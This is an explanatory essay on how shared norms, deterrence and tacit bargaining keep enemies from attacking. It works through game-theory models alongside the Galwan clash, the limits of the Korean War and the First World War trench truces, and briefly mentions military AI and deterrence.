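# Shared norms and restraint in conflict: when they deter attack, among people, states and AI systems

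## Attack, deterrence and reliance on a norm: the basic ideas

Restraint in conflict means not using an available harmful option that would bring some immediate gain. Enemies show restraint surprisingly often. They feed prisoners they could shoot, and they fight long wars without using some of their weapons. Shared norms may partly explain this, along with the anger, fear or disgust that each side expects from the other if it breaks them. Game theorists, philosophers and international relations scholars have studied when such expectations stop an attack. The question now extends to AI systems, which may not react to a broken norm as people do.

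On 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley, high in the Himalayas, and at least 20 Indians died. It was the first deadly clash on the border between the two countries in at least 45 years, according to the BBC's *India-China clash*. Both states have nuclear weapons and well-equipped armies, yet the men fought with fists, rocks wrapped in barbed wire and clubs studded with nails, as Dawn's *Fists, stones and clubs* describes. The Indian army said nobody fired a shot. Liu, in *Why are Indian and Chinese soldiers fighting with fists, sticks and rocks?*, traces the restraint to a 1996 agreement.

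Accounts differ on whether the Indian soldiers carried guns. Swarajya reported the Indian government as saying that they did, and that they held their fire because of the border agreements. Banerjee wrote in the *Tribune* that an unarmed Indian party went to investigate a Chinese tent and met men with clubs and machetes. If the government is right, the soldiers showed restraint in the full sense, because they could have fired. If Banerjee is right, they had gone further and relied on the norm. To rely on a norm is to make plans that work only if others keep it. Reliance has benefits, since a patrol without rifles cannot start a war with a nervous shot, but it leaves the relying party exposed if others break the norm.

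### What a norm is

A norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to object when someone breaks it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a more exact definition in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She counts a rule as a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and which situations it covers, and prefer to follow it in those situations provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it too. For some people these beliefs are enough, because they find the expectation reasonable. Others comply only if they also think they may be punished for breaking the rule.

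The preference for following a norm is therefore conditional. A border guard who holds his fire because of a norm would stop holding it if he came to think the other side shoots. Bicchieri contrasts social norms with moral rules, which she thinks people have reason to obey whatever others do. Someone who finds killing repugnant would still find it repugnant in a world without rules or rights.

A norm can also shape behaviour without achieving what people want from it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return. They took the norm of reciprocity seriously, so they avoided incurring the obligation. Similarly, when fighters use nail-studded clubs instead of guns, they obey a rule against firearms, but twenty men still die.

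### Two games

Two simple games largely explain when restraint is sensible. In each, sides A and B choose once, at the same time, whether to hold back or attack. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, the side that holds back gets 0. The games differ only in what the attacker then gets, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the assurance game. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

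| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Assurance game | B restrains | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A attacks** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability, in A's eyes, that B restrains. In the prisoner's dilemma restraint gives A an average of 3p, and attack gives 4p + (1 − p), which comes to 3p + 1. Attack is better by exactly 1 whatever A believes about B. A could be certain of B's good intentions and would still do better to attack, at least in a single round. (Repeated play changes this, because an attack today can cost the attacker cooperation tomorrow.)

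In the assurance game restraint still gives 3p, but attack gives only 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Restraint is at least as good when 3p ≥ p + 1, so in a single game a side should restrain itself only if p, the chance that the other restrains, is at least 1/2. Mutual restraint and mutual attack are both stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. Which one the sides reach depends on what each expects the other to do, and so partly on focal points, which are outcomes that each expects the other to see as the obvious choice.

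Reassurance can prevent an attack when a real conflict resembles the assurance game, but it is useless when the conflict resembles a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, point out that Hobbes did not think of his "war of every man against every man" as a prisoner's dilemma. He thought that most people would prefer peace if they could be sure of their neighbours, but that they have to suspect everybody because they cannot tell the wicked from the righteous.

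Bicchieri claims that a norm can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game for the people who follow it. Her norm-follower differs slightly from a player in the assurance game above, because he ranks exploiting a restrained rival below open fighting. The two stable outcomes are still the same, and giving her four ranked outcomes the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 again yields a threshold of 1/2. She also stresses that the change is reversible, since a norm-follower who meets a defection lowers his estimate of p and may go back to playing the original game. This fits a pattern she cites from repeated laboratory games, where cooperation starts high and then falls steeply once some players defect.

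### Deterrence and credibility

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Writers disagree about which losses should count. Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) describes the range of views. Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of nuclear strategy, wrote in 1966 of preventing action "by fear of consequences". Glenn Snyder, another early theorist, allowed that an aggressor might be "inhibited by his own conscience". Nye regards the question of what to call deterrence as mainly semantic. He is probably right, but the causes of restraint are worth distinguishing because they fail in different circumstances.

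A threat also needs credibility, the degree to which others believe that a party will carry out a threat or promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, attacking a restrained rival is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. Suppose retaliation would reduce an attacker's payoff by 4. If the attacker thinks retaliation has an even chance of happening, the expected loss is 2, so attacking is worth 2 and restraint is better. If the attacker puts the chance at one in five, the expected loss is 0.8, so attacking is worth 3.2 and the threat fails, even though the threatened harm is the same.

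Deterrence, in Schelling's sense, depends on promises as much as threats. As Lonergan (2025) explains in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, an adversary must believe the threat, and also that it will escape punishment if it complies. In the tables, a side that expects to be attacked whatever it does has p = 0, so it gets 0 from restraint and 1 from attacking. Lonergan suggests that military AI could make threats more believable and promises less so, if states delegate decisions to systems they cannot easily recall. Promises about the distant future also face the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

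### Three routes from a norm to restraint

A norm can hold back an attacker through expected retaliation, through the attacker's own inhibition, or through what one may call the precedent effect.

Retaliation is harm done to a violator in response to the violation. It can come from the victim or third parties, and it need not involve force. Nye puts most weight on damage to reputation. He argues that a state that used a nuclear weapon in a minor war against a weaker opponent would lose much of its appeal to everyone else. Retaliation of any kind depends on identifying the violator, which is a serious weakness in cyberspace, where attackers can route their attacks through servers in several countries.

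Inhibition is an agent's own aversion to an act, and it operates even when the agent expects no punishment. It can therefore protect a victim who is too weak to hit back or whom the attacker could harm in secret. Its drawback is that it exists only in the attacker's mind, so a potential victim can look for signs of it but has little means of checking that it is there.

The precedent effect is the loss a violator suffers because its act weakens a norm that it also depends on. It is a special case of what Nye calls entanglement, where an attack damages something the attacker values even if nobody retaliates. In Nye's example, the Chinese military urged the government in 2009 to sell dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. The central bank replied that the sale would cost China dearly, and the government sided with the bank.

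Events after Galwan suggest what such a loss might look like. Rediff's *Ladakh Clash* (2020) reports that India empowered its field commanders to permit firearms in rare cases, a departure from decades of practice. Within three months someone fired shots near Pangong lake, the first in nearly half a century according to the Lowy Institute's *The Crisis after the Crisis*, and each army blamed the other. Chinese soldiers now also had to patrol under the weaker rule, and both countries massed tens of thousands of troops on the border, according to Pasricha's *India says China has scaled back troop numbers along their border* (2026). India's defence ministry recorded a significant reduction on the Chinese side only for 2025. These events do not prove that the precedent effect restrains anyone. It did not prevent the fight in the valley, and the later harms reflect both a weakened norm and ordinary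 military retaliation.

All three routes can be modelled in the prisoner's dilemma as an amount, c, subtracted from the 4 that an attacker gets for striking a restrained rival. Attack then gives (4 − c)p + (1 − p). Restraint is at least as good when cp ≥ 1, so the threshold for p is 1/c. Setting c to 2 produces exactly the assurance game, with its threshold of 1/2, and setting it to 4 lowers the threshold to 1/4. If c is below 1, attack is better whatever the value of p.

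An inhibition so strong that it applies even in self-defence works differently, because the agent subtracts c from both of its payoffs for attacking. Any c above 1 then makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does, so the rival is safe from attack and can easily exploit the agent.

Doubt about a rival's c can undo much of this. Suppose each side knows its own c, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.9. One side in ten has a c below 1 and attacks regardless. Everyone else must then put p at 0.9 or lower, and at 0.9 a side needs a c of at least 1.11 to hold back. Sides below that figure attack too, which raises the share of attackers to 21 per cent. Repeating the step raises it to 37 per cent, then 68 per cent, then everyone. Baliga and Sjöström prove a general version, which they call the Hobbesian trap. War can be certain even when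 very few sides would attack a peaceful rival, provided that the sides are unsure enough about each other and none would hold back in all circumstances.

### Whose reliance protects whom

Relying on another's restraint is easily confused with having them rely on yours, but the two have nearly opposite implications. Suppose country A sends its fishing boats out without an escort because it expects country B not to sink them. A's reliance on B's restraint does not by itself give B a reason to hold back, and it makes the boats easier to sink. Now suppose B's boats also fish these waters without an escort, relying on A's restraint. B then has a reason not to sink A's boats, because doing so may end the norm that protects its own. Through this precedent effect, B's reliance protects A's boats.

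A's own reliance on the norm can still help A, but only by one of the three routes. For example, A might retaliate more fiercely if betrayed, or B's sailors might be unable to bring themselves to fire on people who had trusted them. If none of the routes applies, A's reliance is simply a weakness.

Suppose that dropping the escorts raises A's payoff by 0.5 if B restrains and lowers it by a further 1 if B attacks. A should then drop them only if 0.5p ≥ 1 − p, which means that p, the probability that B restrains, must be at least 2/3. In the assurance game, A should hold its fire once p reaches 1/2. If p is between 1/2 and 2/3, A should therefore hold its fire but keep the escorts. This is roughly what the Indian government said its soldiers were doing at Galwan, where they carried guns but did not use them.

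### Which reactions do the work

The human reactions that matter here are mainly anger, fear, revulsion and guilt. An angry victim may retaliate even with nothing left to gain, and an attacker who knows this has to take the threat more seriously. For the threat to deter, the attacker has to fear the response. But fear of being attacked lowers a side's estimate p, and in the assurance game a side whose estimate drops below 1/2 will strike first.

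Revulsion and guilt work mostly through inhibition, although revulsion among onlookers can also bring retaliation. Guilt depends more on the other side's conduct. Bicchieri argues that guilt and resentment presuppose expectations that people accept as legitimate. It makes no sense to resent a faulty computer, though one may resent a seller who knew about the fault. By the same reasoning, someone whom others have repeatedly lied to feels no guilt about lying to them. If that is right, guilt does little to restrain an attacker who believes the enemy broke the rules first. Revulsion at killing should last longer, but Bicchieri notes that the testimony of concentration camp survivors and the recollections of SS officers show that it can wear away too.

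The precedent effect could restrain even an attacker with no feelings, provided that the attacker depended on the norm and could foresee that anger or fear would lead others to stop following it.

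## How enemies settle on limits without an agreement

India and China wrote their rule against firearms into a border agreement. Other enemies have kept to limits that nobody negotiated, sometimes while their governments were barely in contact. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) compared their problem to that of a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store. Each has to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is guessing too, and they will probably meet if the same place seems obvious to both. Schelling called the process tacit bargaining when the parties also want different outcomes.

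### Guessing what the other will guess

Schelling gave an informal sample, usually of about 40 people, puzzles in which they could not communicate and won only if their answers matched. Asked to name heads or tails, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. Asked to write any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1. Asked where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

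A focal point has to be unique as well as prominent. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who headed for the house all met, while the four who preferred a crossroads each picked a different one.

Unlike lost couples, enemies each want the other to concede more. To add this kind of conflict to the coin question, Schelling changed the prizes so that matching on heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, while matching on tails paid the reverse. Even so, 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads. It made sense for the B's to accept the smaller prize, because a B who chose tails would probably get nothing.

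But the benefit was smaller than Schelling suggests. If every A is paired with every B, their answers match 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for people tossing coins. The average A earns $1.66 instead of $1.25, and the average B still earns $1.25. Stronger cues worked better. When three players had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order, with the largest prize for the player whose letter came first, 33 of 40 used alphabetical order, including 14 of the 16 who held the letter C and so gained least from that order.

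In one explicitly military puzzle, two commanders each had to draw a line for their troops to occupy, and they would avoid a clash only if the lines coincided. Fourteen people on each side drew theirs along the river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have avoided a clash.

### Why "no gas" is easier than "some gas"

Schelling concluded that limits reached without talking will usually depend on differences of kind rather than degree. His main example is poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies never used against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War. A side that wanted to allow some gas would have had to show, by its conduct alone, whether gas was acceptable against soldiers but not towns, for defenders but not attackers, or only after a warning. An enemy who saw one gas attack could not have told which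 of these rules it followed. A complete absence of gas is much harder to misread. Some of the compromises might have been fairer, but they would not have worked unless the enemy could guess them.

A side that is retreating can also stop more credibly at a conspicuous point. A bargainer who lowers his demand from 60 per cent to 50 can plausibly stop there. If he goes down to 49, Schelling says, the other side will assume that he "has hit the skids" and will keep pushing. An army that falls back to a river can likewise count on the enemy to expect a stand there, but not if it stops a mile behind the river.

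Schelling saw the same pattern in American aid to the French in Indochina. The United States sent equipment but no troops, and it could have added air support while still visibly withholding ground forces. Sending a few battalions would not have signaled a limit, because nothing distinguishes the first few from the next few.

Enemies can settle on a limit without an agreement only if both sides notice the same feature and each knows that the other notices it too. People trying to find each other on a circular plain may walk to its centre, but only mathematicians would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. A limit can therefore be unfair, or have no legal force, and still hold. If either side breaks the limit, the two may not find another in time.

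### The limits of the Korean War

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. The United States led a United Nations force to defend the South, and China entered the war on the North's side that autumn. In his later book *Arms and Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling stresses that within certain limits the fighting was as intense as in the world wars.

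In the Korean War, the United States used no nuclear weapons and never authorised its pilots to enter Chinese or Soviet airspace, according to *Within Limits*, an official Air Force history (Thompson and Nalty, 1996). The second rule made some targets harder to attack. In November 1950 General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, wanted to cut the bridges over the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, because large numbers of Chinese troops were crossing them. His crews could attack only the Korean end, and they had to fly along the river to stay out of China. On 8 November nine B-29 bombers attacked the two bridges at Sinuiju from above 18,000 feet, but both bridges stayed open. Another 70 bombers dropped more than 500 tons of incendiaries on Sinuiju itself, on the Korean bank, and destroyed about 60 per cent of it.

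The communist side also held back. MacArthur complained that China was fighting with everything it had while he was forbidden to do the same, and President Truman dismissed him in April 1951. Smithsonian magazine's *The Redacted Testimony That Fully Explains Why General MacArthur Was Fired* recounts what the joint chiefs of staff then told senators in secret. Omar Bradley, their chairman, said the Chinese had sent no aircraft against American front-line troops, Korean ports or the bases in Japan. "We are fighting under rather favorable rules for ourselves," he said. Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief, added that both sides had sanctuaries and that the port of Pusan was very important to the Americans.

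Schelling also lists American ships at sea, which the enemy attacked only from shore batteries. His claim that the enemy bombed nothing in South Korea is slightly overstated, since enemy fighters strafed Suwon airfield, south of Seoul, in the first week of the war.

It is hard to say how far these limits were a bargain. The joint chiefs did think about reciprocity. Joe Collins, the army chief, had feared that bombing across the Yalu would lead Soviet aircraft to attack an American corps while it was escaping by sea. But Vandenberg described his service as "a shoestring air force", with 80 to 85 per cent of its tactical strength already in Korea, so the United States may have refrained from bombing China partly because it lacked the aircraft. American testimony is also poor evidence of why Chinese and Soviet leaders held back their own aircraft.

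The Soviet limit was partly a pretence. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that Soviet fighter pilots joined the war in Chinese uniforms and in aircraft with Chinese markings. They had orders to speak Korean on the radio and to keep away from UN-held territory, where a crash would expose them. The Americans soon heard them speaking Russian. Yet the US government kept the secret for about half a century, according to Lawfare's review of Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars*. Carson argues that both governments wanted to control escalation, and *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) likewise treats secrecy between adversaries as a way of sustaining limits. If so, the two governments were avoiding open acknowledgement of their combat with each other, which went on for years.

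### A convention without shared values

Rivals need very little in common to keep a convention. The biologist John Maynard Smith showed this with the Hawk-Dove game, which he used to study contests between animals. Two rivals compete for a prize worth 2 points. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury takes away 4 points. A dove makes a show of competing but retreats from a real fight.

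Two hawks each have an even chance of winning 2 or losing 4, so they average −1. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two doves average 1 each. A third type of player follows an ownership rule, fighting if it got there first and yielding if it did not. If everyone is the owner half the time, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove | against the ownership rule |
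|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Ownership rule** | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The first case is a population of hawks and doves in which a share h are hawks. Hawks average −h + 2(1 − h), or 2 − 3h, and doves average 1 − h. When h is 1/2, both average 0.5. If hawks become more common than that, doves do better, and the mix drifts back to half and half.

The ownership rule does better. When two of its followers meet, the owner gets 2 and the intruder gets 0, so each averages 1 over time. Among them, a hawk gets 2 as owner but −1 as intruder, because the owner fights. A dove gets 1 as owner and 0 as intruder. Both average 0.5, so neither can spread once the rule is common.

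The rule works even if nobody believes that owners deserve the prize. Followers of the opposite rule, under which owners yield and intruders fight, also average 1 against each other. But when followers of different rules meet, they either both fight or both hold back, and each averages 0. They would do better as a random mixture of hawks and doves, so it matters a great deal that rivals pick the same rule.

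Game theorists call this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced. Each player chooses an action based on a signal, and none gains by choosing differently while the others follow the signal. Here the signal is who arrived first. An owner who expects the intruder to yield gets 2 from fighting and 1 from holding back. An intruder who expects a fight gets 0 from yielding and −1 from fighting. The signal eliminates fights between two hawks, which otherwise make up a quarter of all contests, and doubles the average payoff from 0.5 to 1. A river or a border can serve as the signal between armies.

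The arrangement works only if the harm from an injury outweighs the value of the prize. With a prize of 6, two hawks would average 1 each, so an intruder would rather fight than leave with nothing.

### Lines that mean different things to each side

The 38th parallel was the border between the two Koreas when the war began. No natural feature marks it, but it was on everybody's map. On 27 September 1950, with the North Korean army in flight, Truman authorised MacArthur to cross it. Six days later China's foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American soldiers crossed, according to the summary of the History and Public Policy Program's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950). The version that Washington passed to its embassies, in Webb's telegram *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular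 Offices* (1950), included an exception for a crossing by South Koreans alone. By Schelling's standards this was a very clear limit, since it combined a famous line with a difference of nationality.

American troops crossed anyway. Thompson and Nalty write that the Americans dismissed China's warnings as propaganda. When 100 fighter planes appeared on an airfield just across the Yalu, the American air commander took them for a show of strength to back up Beijing's threats. But Ovodenko (2007) writes in *(Mis)interpreting Threats* that even officials who doubted China would intervene grew more worried as the signals came in.

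The two sides also disagreed about what an advance would mean. Chinese leaders believed that the United States would enter North Korea to carry the war into China and restore Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader they had just defeated. Washington received this account through several intermediaries, in the telegram *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* (1950). Meanwhile, the Americans took care not to bomb across the Yalu and evidently saw the river as the line that mattered. By late November, some 300,000 Chinese troops were in North Korea.

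The parallel itself may not have been decisive. *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (2015) reports that earlier Western scholars almost unanimously believed the decision to cross it triggered China's entry. Schelling argued instead, in *Arms and Influence*, that China came in mainly to stop the Americans from conquering all of Korea, and that no single incident had released it from an obligation to stay out. The Americans could have stopped at another conspicuous place, the narrow "waist" of the peninsula further north. Halting there might have kept China out if Schelling was right, but would have been too late if the decision to cross the parallel had already triggered China's entry.

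The Hawk-Dove game gives a rough idea of how much disagreement a convention can withstand. Suppose both rivals think they are the owner in a share e of contests. Those contests become fights worth −1 to each, and the rest still average 1, so the overall average is 1 − 2e. Once e is above 1/4, the rivals do worse than they would with no convention. Yet the convention stays stable until e reaches 1/3, because up to that point a rival who believes it is the owner still does better to fight. Between those values, the rivals would do better without the convention, but none gains by abandoning it alone.

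Limits survive accidental violations more easily than deliberate ones. In the autumn of 1950, two lost American pilots repeatedly strafed a Soviet air base in Siberia, and other American aircraft mistakenly hit targets on the Chinese side of the Yalu. After the Siberian raid, the air force moved the pilots' group commander to another post and court-martialled the pilots, who were acquitted. The ban on bombing China stayed in force, even though pilots chasing enemy fighters sometimes ignored the border.

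### Hindsight and passion

Focal points are easy to identify after the event. By mid-1951 the front in Korea lay across the 38th parallel, so the parallel now looks like the natural place to stop. If the armies had stopped at the peninsula's narrow waist or at the Yalu River, those would look natural too. Schelling's account could fit almost any outcome unless someone can identify the focal point in advance.

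Schelling's puzzles show how one might test a prediction about where people will coordinate, by asking them to coordinate first and checking the prediction afterwards. But the puzzles are weak evidence about what Chinese and American generals would both have found obvious in war. Schelling called his sample unscientific, and he suspected that so many people chose Grand Central as a meeting place because they lived in New Haven.

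The answers also changed with the information people were given. When two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax, most settled on $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most went back to equal shares. He said his analysis gave a better idea of where to look for limits but no new sense of how likely they were.

Echevarria (2018), in *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, argues more broadly that Schelling reduced war to a series of rational decisions, leaving out passion and the possibility that one side will accept any loss. He points out that in Korea both sides treated the return of prisoners as non-negotiable, though they were willing to bargain over most other things.

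This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to extract concessions with measured force, but it weakens the account of limits less. The ownership rule requires no deliberation, and the United States kept its ban on bombing China despite the deadlock over prisoners. However, Echevarria is right about opponents who will accept any loss. For them, the prize outweighs the injury, so the ownership rule fails.

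### When a limited reply stays limited

A shared line does not by itself explain why a war does not cross it. Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, study this with a game in which a challenger decides whether to start a conflict. If it does, the defender can concede, reply in kind or escalate across a line that both sides recognise. If the defender replies in kind, the challenger can stop, which leaves a limited conflict, or escalate, and the defender then decides whether to escalate too. Both sides prefer peace to a limited conflict, and a limited conflict to all-out war.

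In this game, limited conflict never happens if each side knows the other's preferences, because the challenger attacks only when it knows the defender will concede. Limited conflict happens only when the challenger misjudges the defender. The challenger attacks, hoping for an easy win, and the defender fights back at the same level. The challenger then infers that the defender would probably fight at the next level too, so it stops.

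In the numerical example, a concession is worth 100 to the challenger, peace 60 and a limited conflict 40. Escalation is worth 45 if the defender gives in. If it leads to all-out war, it is worth 25 to a challenger who would rather fight than back down. Let q be the chance that the defender will reply in kind. The example also uses q for the chance that a defender who has replied in kind would match an escalation.

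Suppose defenders who are unwilling to reply in kind concede. Attacking is then worth 100(1 − q) + 40q, which is more than 60 if q is below 2/3. After a reply in kind, escalating is worth 25q + 45(1 − q), which is less than 40 if q is above 1/4. Limited conflicts can therefore occur when q is between 1/4 and 2/3. A more formidable defender deters the attack, and a reply in kind from a less formidable one would not stop the challenger from escalating.

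Kilgour and Zagare see Korea as an example. The UN command crossed the 38th parallel thinking that China would probably stay out, and the US defence secretary decided to limit the war within days of China's intervention. They also doubt Schelling's later view that a crisis is a competition in risk-taking, because American and Soviet leaders were extremely cautious in the worst crises of the Cold War.

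The model's conditions are necessary for limited conflict but do not guarantee it. Whenever the game has an equilibrium that allows limited conflict, it also has one that rules limited conflict out, so the players still face the kind of coordination problem Schelling described. The model also assumes that both sides always know when someone has crossed the line, but in October 1950 Washington and Beijing did not agree on which line that was.

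## How reciprocal punishment keeps limits in force

Enemies who agree on where a limit lies may still gain by crossing it. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by crossing the limit whatever the other does, so neither would respect it. But soldiers who break a truce usually face the same enemy again, and if that enemy will retaliate, restraint can be the better choice.

### How much the future must matter

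In this example, two sides play the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section indefinitely, with the same payoffs in every round. Each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the other side gets 0. Each side values a point in the next round at w points now, where w is between 0 and 1. A low w may reflect impatience, or doubt that there will be a next round. Both sides hold back until somebody attacks, and then both attack in every later round.

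A side that keeps to restraint earns 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, which equals 3/(1 − w). A side that attacks earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + w/(1 − w). Restraint is at least as good when 3/(1 − w) ≥ 4 + w/(1 − w), which simplifies to 3 ≥ 4 − 3w. So w must be at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or 1/3.

This condition is fairly easy to meet. If w is simply the probability that the conflict lasts another round, a one-in-three chance is enough. But the sides must not know when the conflict will end. If both knew which round was the last, each would attack in it, because no punishment could follow. Neither would then gain anything from restraint in the round before, so both would attack in that round too, and so on back to the first.

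Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. If both sides care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play can be stable, provided that each side averages more than it could secure against a rival trying to keep its payoff as low as possible. Here that minimum is 1, so permanent restraint easily qualifies, but so does extortion. Suppose A attacks in every other round while B always holds back. A averages 3.5 and B only 1.5, but B accepts this because refusing would bring permanent fighting, worth 1 per round. With these payoffs the arrangement is stable once w reaches about 0.77. Permanent mutual attack is also stable, whatever the value of w.

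The theorem therefore shows only that restraint is possible between patient enemies. Whether they show restraint depends, as in the assurance game, on what they expect of each other.

### Accidents and forgiveness

Permanent punishment works badly in war because one side will eventually attack by mistake. If each side has a 1 per cent chance of attacking by accident in any round, the first accident comes after about 50 rounds on average, and it ends restraint permanently.

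Tit for tat is a milder rule. A side that follows it begins with restraint and then copies its rival's last move. An attacker gains 1 and loses 3 in the next round, so the threshold for w is again 1/3. But if both sides follow this rule and A attacks by accident, B retaliates in the next round while A, copying B's earlier restraint, holds back. They then keep switching roles, so each side alternates between 4 and 0, an average of 2 a round instead of 3. A second accidental attack can turn this feud into constant fighting, which gives each side 1 a round.

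One remedy is for each side to ignore an attack with some probability g and hold back anyway. An attacker still gains 1 now but loses 3 in the next round only with probability 1 − g, so attacking brings no net gain as long as 3w(1 − g) ≥ 1. For very patient sides, with w close to 1, g can be nearly 2/3. If w is 1/2, g can be at most 1/3, and if w is 1/3, g must be 0, which means the sides must answer every attack.

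The table shows what forgiveness achieves between patient sides when 1 per cent of intended acts of restraint turn into attacks.

| Share of attacks forgiven | Average reprisals after one accident | Long-run payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | No end | 1.00 |
| 1/10 | 9 | 2.82 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.94 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 2.97 |

Even a little forgiveness repairs most of the damage. Raising the rate of forgiveness above 2/3 adds very little stability and lets attackers gain from deliberate attacks. The calculation assumes that victims cannot tell an accident from an attack, and that they retaliate even though doing so often harms them too. Anger may be part of the reason they retaliate.

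### Live and let live

During the First World War, British and German infantry in many parts of the Western Front avoided killing each other between major battles. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod treated this "live and let live" system as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He took his evidence from the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had collected diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all 57 British divisions.

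In Axelrod's analysis, the players are battalions of about 1,000 men, facing each other across 100 to 400 yards of open ground. Killing the men opposite would help a battalion if a battle came, so in the short run it was better to shoot. But both battalions preferred quiet to an exchange of casualties, and they faced each other in the trenches long enough for that preference to affect whether they fired.

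Some truces began at mealtimes. Both armies brought up rations after dark, and by November 1914 men in one British unit were laughing and talking as they carried the food back. One soldier pointed out that the British could easily shell the crowded supply road behind the German lines, but the Germans would then do the same to them. Bad weather started other truces, which sometimes outlasted the rain. Soldiers also made agreements by shouting to the other side, until their commanders court-martialled some of them and punished whole battalions.

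After that, the two sides communicated mostly by how they fired. German snipers shot at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, which showed the British that they could hit a man if they chose. British gunners fired an "evening gun" at seven o'clock, always at the same target, and some Germans crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. Commanders behind the lines took the firing for an attack, but it was predictable enough for the enemy to learn when and where it was safe to walk.

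The soldiers punished breaches severely. One British officer wrote that his men seldom used rifle grenades because the Germans sent back three for every one. Retaliation on this scale could easily have escalated, since an exchange at three for one dies out only if fewer than a third of the grenades draw a reply. Axelrod thinks many went unanswered, partly because the side that had started the trouble often let the matter rest and partly because many shots missed. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, notes that attacks and retaliation kept recurring without escalating, which tit for tat can explain only if it includes some forgiveness.

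Explanations also helped. Once, when a salvo landed while British and Saxon soldiers were standing in the open, a Saxon climbed onto his parapet, shouted, "We are very sorry about that; we hope no one was hurt," and blamed the Prussian artillery. Gunners were a persistent problem because they were further back and had less to fear from retaliation. Infantrymen gave the gunners delicacies and asked the artillery's forward observers not to start trouble.

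Raids ended many of the truces. Headquarters ordered parties of ten to 200 men to enter the enemy's trenches and kill or capture whoever they found. A unit could fake a patrol by sending headquarters a piece of enemy wire from a coil it kept, but a raid had to produce prisoners or casualties. Battalions had to attack even when the enemy had kept the truce, so restraint no longer kept soldiers safe, and the men who had lost friends wanted revenge. According to Axelrod, the British high command had begun the raids mainly to show the French that it was doing its share.

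Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) argue in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* that Axelrod's game adds little to Ashworth's history. Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and most of the front was hostile even before the raids increased. He found that truces were overwhelmingly between ordinary units rather than elite ones. The threat of retaliation existed everywhere, so it cannot explain that difference. The folk theorem has the same weakness, since under it truce and constant fighting can both be stable.

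In *Methodology as ideology*, the statistician Andrew Gelman makes the more basic objection that the soldiers were generally not in a prisoner's dilemma, because holding fire reduced their own immediate risk. He wrote on the website Good Authority that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get them to shoot. If so, the truces needed no threat of future punishment. But shooting was dangerous partly because it drew return fire, and the snipers at the cottage wall evidently thought it useful to display that threat. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how long a "round" lasts.

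### Treaties as a list of violations

The men in the trenches had to work out for themselves what counted as a breach. The political scientist James Morrow argues in draft chapters for New York University's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* that treaties can settle this for states in advance.

Morrow treats the laws of war as an equilibrium, in which each side responds in its own best interest and both expect the same pattern of behaviour. Morrow calls this shared expectation a common conjecture. Because many equilibria are possible, a government cannot work out from self-interest alone which acts the enemy will tolerate and which it will punish. A treaty sets out the forbidden acts, and governments ratify it to show publicly that they accept the list.

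One of his examples is ice hockey. Professionals in North America fight often, but usually by mutual consent, and they stop when one man drops to the ice. Fights in international hockey are rare and have no such code. In 1987 a brawl between the Canadian and Soviet junior teams drew in every player, and the officials had to turn off the arena's lights to stop it.

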